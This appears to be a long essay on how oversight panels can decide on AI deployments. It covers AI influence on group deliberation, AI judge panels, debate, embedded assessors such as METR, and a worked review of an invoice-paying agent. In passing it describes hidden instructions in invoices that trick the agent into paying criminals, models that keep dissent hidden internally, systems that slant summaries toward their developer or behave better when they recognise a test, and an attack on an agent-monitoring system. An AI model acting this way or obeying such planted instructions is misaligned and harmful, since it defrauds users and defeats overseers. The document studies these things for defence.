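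AI has been less successful at protecting dissenters. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a system that passed on junior members' objections so that they didn't have to voice them. Senior members admitted ignoring the messages because they came from an AI. Junior members felt less safe speaking up with the system (an average rating of 3.17) than without it (4.25). A person with some authority may need to read anonymous objections aloud, as Westphal suggested for company boards.

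*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams of two people and one AI. Discussions were better than in all-human teams when the AI was supportive and worse when it was contrarian. A contrarian AI also made people feel less safe speaking up. A committee that appoints an AI system as its permanent critic might therefore discourage its human critics from speaking up.

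In Lee and Lee's experiment, participants' opinions changed much more on factual questions than on matters of taste, which fits Deutsch and Gerard's view that a machine exerts hardly any social pressure. But other people in the room can exert it. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent, and some said they challenged it more politely than they would have alone because their partner was watching. A committee member may similarly hesitate to interrupt an AI presenter that her colleagues seem to like.

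People may not know that they are dealing with an AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI teammates into small online groups. The 786 participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the humans, so they did little better than guessing. Software could distinguish the two using the same conversations. A panel would normally know that its own adviser is an AI, but it might not know whether an AI wrote the comments in a public consultation.

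AI systems can also change the words a group uses. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents repeatedly described the same abstract shape to each other. When one participant in eight was an AI agent, the group agreed more closely and the agents adapted to the humans. When a third were agents, agreement weakened, yet the agents contributed 61% of the words that the group settled on. When three-quarters were agents, agreement recovered around the agents' descriptions. Describing a shape is different from approving a drug, but a committee that lets an AI draft its questions, options and minutes may also end up thinking in the AI's terms.

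### Panels of AI judges

Some organisations use several AI models as judges, hoping that one model will catch another's mistakes. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested this by having seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of computer code were correct, first alone and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces of code that the panel could judge in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the exchanges, the panel's vote had been split on two-thirds of its errors, which gave some warning of them, but after three exchanges every wrong verdict was unanimous.

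Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. Asking the models to reconsider, without showing them any other verdicts, produced about 80% of it. But when Shu showed them random verdicts instead of real ones, about nine in ten of their changes followed the random majority. An insider who could mislead the judges on such a panel about each other's views might therefore steer the panel without a good argument.

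A single persuasive agent can also make a decision-maker less accurate. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an AI decision-maker heard from several AI advisers. Even when only one adviser argued for a wrong answer, the decision-maker was less accurate on most tasks if the argument was three paragraphs long instead of one sentence. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies were also swayed by the volume of information.

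*When Order Matters* (2026) found that the first speaker in an AI debate had a disproportionate influence on the final answer. When a strong model spoke after weaker ones, it had less influence and the group was less accurate. A lone AI dissenter, like a human one, has trouble persuading a group. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which recreated the jury from *12 Angry Men* with AI jurors, the jurors tended to stick to their first impressions, and the dissenter rarely persuaded them.

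When an AI judge gives in, it may change only its stated answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had switched to the majority's answer on factual questions. The models still represented the fact behind their original answer. Agreement on an AI panel can therefore hide disagreement, as a juror's vote can.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion improved the answers of groups of different AI models, but not of groups of copies of one model. Shu's panel also used different models but hardly improved, so variety alone isn't enough. Whether or not discussion helps, a committee loses nothing by recording each model's verdict before the models see one another's.

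### One adviser or two opponents

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They hoped each system would expose the other's errors, so that the judge could reach the right answer while knowing less than either. Researchers usually compare this setup with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

The quiz experiment shows that a single adviser may help very little. People whose AI adviser was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer did no better than people who worked alone. The AI had a great deal of knowledge, but the quiz takers couldn't tell when to trust it.

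Early tests of debate were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read. These judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two opposing human debaters and 74% after hearing a single human adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on a similar task. Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

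Other results from 2024 were less favourable to debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser. But debate was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. On other tasks, the results were mixed.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied panels of three and seven judges who discussed a debate, including panels on which most members began with the wrong answer. People corrected their judgments, but weaker AI models didn't. A committee therefore has reason to listen to an AI debate itself rather than ask a weaker model to listen and report the winner.

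Debate suits an oversight committee because its members usually lack information that the advisers have. It works for much the same reason as hearing two human experts with opposite biases, and like those experts, the debaters need access to the underlying data. Two copies of one model may share a mistaken belief that neither will challenge, so the committee should use models from different developers if possible.

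These experiments mostly used questions with a known answer so that researchers could tell whether the judge was right. A committee deciding whether a risk is acceptable has no known answer to check its decision against. Debate may help the committee establish the facts, but the experiments don't show that it would help the committee weigh them better.

### How an AI insider differs from a human one

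A human insider has to choose which members to lobby, but an AI system can talk to all of them at once. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader. Suppose all five members of a panel oppose a proposal, each talks to the persuader separately, and each changes sides independently at these rates. The proposal would win a majority 46% of the time with the AI and between 9% and 22% of the time with a human. Real members would probably be harder to persuade than survey participants, but a human insider would also struggle to find time for five long conversations before the vote.

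An AI's main advantage over a human persuader is that it can answer questions in detail, at any hour, for as many members as want to ask. Its tirelessness matters less. The human persuaders in the 2026 study showed no sign of fatigue, even after several conversations in a row, and in the quiz experiment the AI was the one whose influence declined with repetition.

Human insiders have advantages too. A chief executive may have known the directors for ten years, and can offer friendship, invitations or a seat on another board. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, so the AI's lead might shrink or disappear against someone the members already trust. If members behave like the quiz takers, they also seem likely to forgive a colleague's mistake more easily than a machine's.

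The biggest difference in the committee's favour is that an AI system's conversations can all be saved, while a phone call from a human insider usually leaves no trace. Much of what is known about OpenAI's board came out only because of a lawsuit. If an AI system tells the physician that a side effect is rare and tells the statistician that the data can't show how common it is, anyone who reads both conversations can spot the contradiction.

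The committee can also repeat a briefing exactly, which it cannot do with a person who remembers the last one. For example, an auditor could have fresh copies of the system summarise one safety file 50 times with the developer's name on it and 50 times with a competitor's. If the summaries mention a serious fault 20 times for the developer and 45 times for the competitor, the system is favouring the developer. A single summary could not show this, because leaving out one fault might be an accident.

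These checks work only if the committee controls the logs and the auditor tests the same version of the system, with the same instructions, that the members used. Even then, a system that can recognise a test might behave better during it. Logging may also change how the members behave. Federal Reserve officials asked fewer questions once they knew that the public would read their transcripts, and a committee member may not want colleagues to see her asking an AI basic questions, such as what a confidence interval is. Letting only an auditor read the logs would reduce that problem.

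An AI system can also hold more roles at once than a human insider usually does. The same system might write the file, answer questions about it, summarise the discussion and draft the minutes. If it leaves a failed test out of the file, it may leave it out of its answers and the minutes too, and the members will see three accounts that agree. The experiments described here tested these roles separately, so they can't show how much influence a system gains by holding all of them. To check whether the accounts agree because they are accurate, a committee can have a person or a different system write at least one of them from the original data.

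## A review procedure for panels that decide on AI deployments

When a company considers releasing a powerful AI model, its own staff run most of the tests and write the file, and its executives usually make the decision. The table compares three leading companies, using the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, along with the OpenAI documents described in the first section.

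| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the release | An internal Safety Advisory Group, then the Safety and Security Committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Who appoints them | Company leaders appoint the group, and the foundation's board appoints the committee | The board appoints the chief executive, and the company designates the officer | Not stated |
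| Who briefs them | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the officer | The councils |
| Who can overrule | The committee and the board | The board, through its general powers | Not stated |

OpenAI's committee is the only body in the table that has explicit power to halt a release and has no executives as members. Anthropic had to send its decisions to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither had to approve them. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. Anthropic has since changed how it governs and reviews its risk assessments, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

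### Outside assessors and what they may publish

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's. The six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own results under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

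OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. As recently as June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its post about the GPT-5.6 Sol model (METR, 2026).

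A right to redact can still keep much of the evidence from readers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though the agreement let METR tell readers so.

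A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. In a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The same day, in a letter with the same heading, Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. As Byrne's request implies, the risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish something, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from the people who have to judge the risk.

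The assessors' independence is a separate question. METR runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for this assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing METR's social ties to AI companies, its small staff and Anthropic's power to withdraw its access.

METR acknowledged part of this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing that its need for good relationships with companies affected the assessment's design and some of its judgments. It let companies drop out silently, contested relatively few redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. So even an assessor that takes no money can have a reason to avoid offending companies.

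Payment is another reason. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that the company said when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better. There are also no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

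### Testing the company's file

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

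The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A panel that read only the conclusion wouldn't learn that the main reason for it gets weaker as models become more capable. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

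Other reviews followed the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research, though other evidence led METR to agree with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

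Even a careful reading of a file can miss weaknesses that a test would find. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But a test needs a claim it could disprove. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies rarely make such claims about safety, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. An assessor's verdict on that question is still largely expert judgment, and a panel should treat it as such.

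### What happened to bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have a mixed record. In 2009, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described examiners who deferred to the banks, staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and a search for consensus that watered down their findings. One employee recalled seeing "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job.

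Beim relied on interviews, which can't show how much the deference changed the examiners' conclusions. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, offers better evidence. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so both grade the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The economists attributed the state examiners' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources. They found no support for the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

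This suggests that banning job offers wouldn't be enough to keep an AI assessor strict. An assessor who wants a particular company to win the race may be lenient for much the same reason as a state examiner who worries about local jobs. Panels can reduce this risk by choosing the assessor themselves, giving them enough staff and replacing them every few years.

Having few examiners seems to be worse than having imperfect ones. In 1983, the American regulator of savings institutions moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the staff stayed behind. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in a 2021 study that the institutions this office supervised then took more risks and were more likely to fail.

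Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An annual audit may show that a company ignored its own procedure, but often only after the system has been released, so a panel still needs a procedure for making each decision.

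### One release, from the request to the review

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that reads invoices and pays them. Forty firms use it in a trial, and the company wants to offer it to 5,000. The head of product has worked on it for two years and has promised a partner a launch date. She presents the proposal to a panel of five voting members: an accountant, a lawyer, a security specialist, a statistician and a consumer advocate. The main danger is that criminals will trick the agent into paying them by hiding instructions in an invoice.

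The panel meets for an hour before it sees any results. It decides to vote in 25 days and agrees that the trial will continue at 40 firms if no proposal passes. It also sets a limit of one fraudulent payment per 1,000 malicious invoices. Under its standing rules, a product that handles money needs four votes.

**The evidence.** The company has tested the agent on 300 malicious invoices, and the agent resisted them all. The statistician asks how often an unsafe agent would have done as well. An agent that fails once in 500 times, twice the limit, would pass this test with probability

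0.998³⁰⁰ = 0.55

The panel therefore has an outside assessor try 3,000 new malicious invoices. Such an agent would handle all of them correctly only 0.2% of the time. A test this strict can also fail a good agent. One that makes a mistake on only 1 in 10,000 malicious invoices would still make at least one in about a quarter of such tests, so the panel agrees in advance that a single failure will lead to a longer test rather than a rejection.

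The assessor sends the full results to the panel, and the company can ask for redactions only in the published version. The assessor's fee comes from a fund that the company fills at the start of each year, so the fee doesn't depend on the result.

The agent pays 12 of the 3,000 invoices, or 0.4%. At that rate, if 5,000 firms each received 20 malicious invoices a year, they would make a total of 400 fraudulent payments a year.

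Before opening the briefing file, members write down their concerns. If, for example, three of the five want to know who would bear the losses and the file doesn't cover this, the head of product must answer all five members in writing.

**Private contact.** The head of product phones the accountant twice and tells her that the security specialist is comfortable with the agent. She records this in the contact log. The specialist reads the entry and replies that he had said only that the documentation was clear.

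On the day of the meeting, members hand in their pre-ballots, and the secretary reads out the facts and concerns they list, leaving out names and votes. The members talk for 45 minutes without the head of product, who then returns to answer questions. She tells them that her engineers have fixed the weakness, but nobody outside the company has tested the fix.

As another option, the consumer advocate proposes releasing the agent to 500 firms and having an employee at each firm approve every payment. Even if the fix doesn't work, fraudulent payments would stay below the limit as long as employees caught more than three-quarters of them.

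**The vote.** The members privately rank the three options. Two rank the full release first, two the limited release and one the existing trial. The three who don't rank the limited release first all rank it second, so in paired comparisons it beats the full release by three to two and the trial by four to one. The panel then votes electronically on whether to approve the limited release, with all votes hidden until the last one is in, and approves it by four to one.

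The secretary writes down the conditions for deployment and the head of product's prediction that, with 90% probability, the agent will fall for fewer than ten malicious invoices in the first year. An auditor outside the company keeps the pre-ballots.

By the review a year later, the 500 firms had received about 10,000 malicious invoices. The agent fell for 43 of them, close to the 40 that the assessor's test implied, so the fix had apparently done little. Employees stopped 36 of the payments, and the seven that went through were within the limit. But five of those seven were at 60 firms where the company had switched off employee approval because the customers found it tedious. Those firms received about 1,200 malicious invoices, so their rate was four times the limit. The panel requires the company to restore the approval condition before it will discuss any expansion, and it will give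 less weight to the head of product's next prediction.

The following table gives the cost of each step and the type of evidence behind it. "Judgment" means that none of the studies in the earlier sections tested the step.

| Step | Time it adds | Evidence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the fallback, date and limit | 1 hour per member | Field data for the fallback, theory for the limit | The limit changes after the results arrive |
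| Commission an outside test | 2 weeks for two assessors | Theory, and field data from banks | The company chooses the test cases |
| Write down concerns before reading | 30 minutes per member | Judgment | Everyone's concerns match the file's headings |
| Log contacts and share answers | 15 minutes per member | Judgment for the log, theory for sharing | The log is empty but members know each other's views |
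| Write a pre-ballot | 15 minutes per member | Laboratory | Members fill it in after talking |
| Meet without the insider | 45 minutes per member | Theory | Nobody admits to not having read the file |
| Add and rank options | 15 minutes per member | Laboratory for adding options, theory for ranking | The company's proposal is always the only option |
| Vote at the same time, with four votes needed | None | Field data for hiding votes, theory for the threshold | Members announce their votes beforehand |
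| Record predictions and conditions | 1 hour for the secretary | Judgment | Nobody can find last year's predictions |
| Review the outcome | 2 hours per member | Judgment | The company collected no data on outcomes |

The additional steps take each member about five hours, including two hours a year later. The outside test is by far the most expensive step.

### Briefings written by AI

The agent's file would probably be too long for part-time members to read in full. Anthropic's August report, for example, is 186 pages long. AI can help members with the reading if the panel's secretary, rather than the company, chooses the system and writes its instructions.

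The panel can have two systems from different developers summarise the original test data separately. Suppose the first lists eight serious faults and the second lists six, and five faults appear on both lists. Together they have found nine. The second system found five of the first one's eight, so if the two make independent mistakes, it finds about five-eighths of all faults. Its six faults then suggest a total of

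6 / (5/8) = 9.6

So there is probably about one more fault that neither system found. Models with similar training tend to miss the same things, which would make the true number higher. A person should still read the parts of the data where a missed fault would do the most harm.

The secretary also checks ten random claims in each summary against the data. At the error rates that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, checking ten claims would find at least one error 97% of the time in the most persuasive set-ups and 83% in the average one. Each summary should also be short, so that it doesn't persuade by volume alone.

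The system under review should never write the panel's only briefing about itself. Anthropic's August report included a review by Claude, its own model, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may turn up real errors, but a panel can't count it as an independent opinion.

### When members consult an AI privately

Members will probably also ask an AI for help at home, and several may ask the same one. Suppose that the system judges proposals correctly 80% of the time, that members are right 70% of the time on their own, and that all errors are independent. Under majority rule, the panel's accuracy depends on how many members adopt the system's answer:

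| Members who adopt the AI's answer | Chance that the panel is right |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| One | 86% |
| Two | 85% |
| Three or more | 80% |

An AI adviser that is better than any member helps the panel if one or two members follow it, but makes the panel's decisions worse if three do, because the AI then decides every vote. The danger is greater if the AI favours approval, since three members who follow it would pass every bad proposal.

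The panel can let all members use an AI to explain terms and find passages, but appoint one member to ask for the AI's overall opinion and report it at the meeting. The others shouldn't ask any AI how to vote until they have handed in their pre-ballots. The panel should provide a system that doesn't come from the company under review, and only the auditor should read the conversations.

Nobody can stop members from consulting AI systems on their phones at home, so members should state on the pre-ballot which AI systems they used and for what. If several members make the same factual mistake and it isn't in the file, they may have had the same undisclosed adviser.

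### Decisions that can't wait

Critics can reasonably object that a slow review also does harm. If the agent saved each of 5,000 firms $50 a day, a 25-day delay would cost them $6.25 million. If fraudulent payments averaged $20,000, releasing the agent without limits would cost $8 million a year. These figures are close enough that a panel shouldn't assume waiting is safer. But the outside test takes up two of the three and a half weeks in the example, and the company could avoid much of that delay by bringing in the assessor before the product is finished.

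Some decisions can't wait even a week, such as whether to release a corrected version tonight because criminals are exploiting a flaw. The company should always be free to restrict or withdraw a product without asking the panel, but an urgent release still needs a vote. The secretary can phone the members, and each sends in a written vote before hearing anyone else's, which takes about an hour in total. If the usual four approve, the release can go ahead, but the approval lapses after 14 days unless the full panel confirms it. If more than a few releases a year use this procedure, the panel should check whether the emergencies were real.

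### Keeping the people who know most

The procedure bars the head of product from voting and from making unrecorded phone calls, but lets her present the evidence, answer questions and correct mistakes. The FDA studies in the section on voting suggest that a panel that excluded her entirely would probably make worse decisions.

Mistakes are most likely to go uncorrected in the members' private session, so before the vote the chair can give the head of product a list of the factual statements members are relying on, without saying who made them. She has an hour to correct any errors and must cite the data. Her engineers can also talk to members directly, and those with bad news can do so without her knowledge.

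An expert with no stake in the product may still have worked in the industry or have friends at the company. If the panel rejected everyone with such ties, few people who could understand the tests would be left. The panel can instead disclose the ties and pair an assessor who knows the company well with one who doesn't.

### When the procedure becomes a ritual

The examiners Beim described had access and procedures, and still deferred. A panel can likewise fill in every form and approve everything the company wants. Counting how often the safeguards change a decision won't reliably reveal this deference, because some safeguards work by deterrence. A company that knows the panel will pay for 3,000 test invoices may fix its agent before asking for approval, and the panel's record will then show a series of easy approvals.

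A better test is for the auditor to give the panel, two or three times a year, a disguised old case with a serious fault that came to light only later. Members know that this will happen but not when, and the auditor reveals the test before anyone acts on the decision. One miss is weak evidence of a problem, since even a panel that catches 80% of such faults will sometimes miss one. But that panel would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so three consecutive misses are strong evidence that the real catch rate is lower. The auditor can then check whether the fault was missing from the briefing, or whether a member noticed it and kept quiet.

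The panel can also test which steps it could drop. If it reviews 40 minor updates a year, it could draw lots to decide which 20 get a members-only session, then compare how many new questions and amendments come up in each group. One panel would need several years to learn much from this, but ten panels using the same rules and pooling their results could learn as much in one year.
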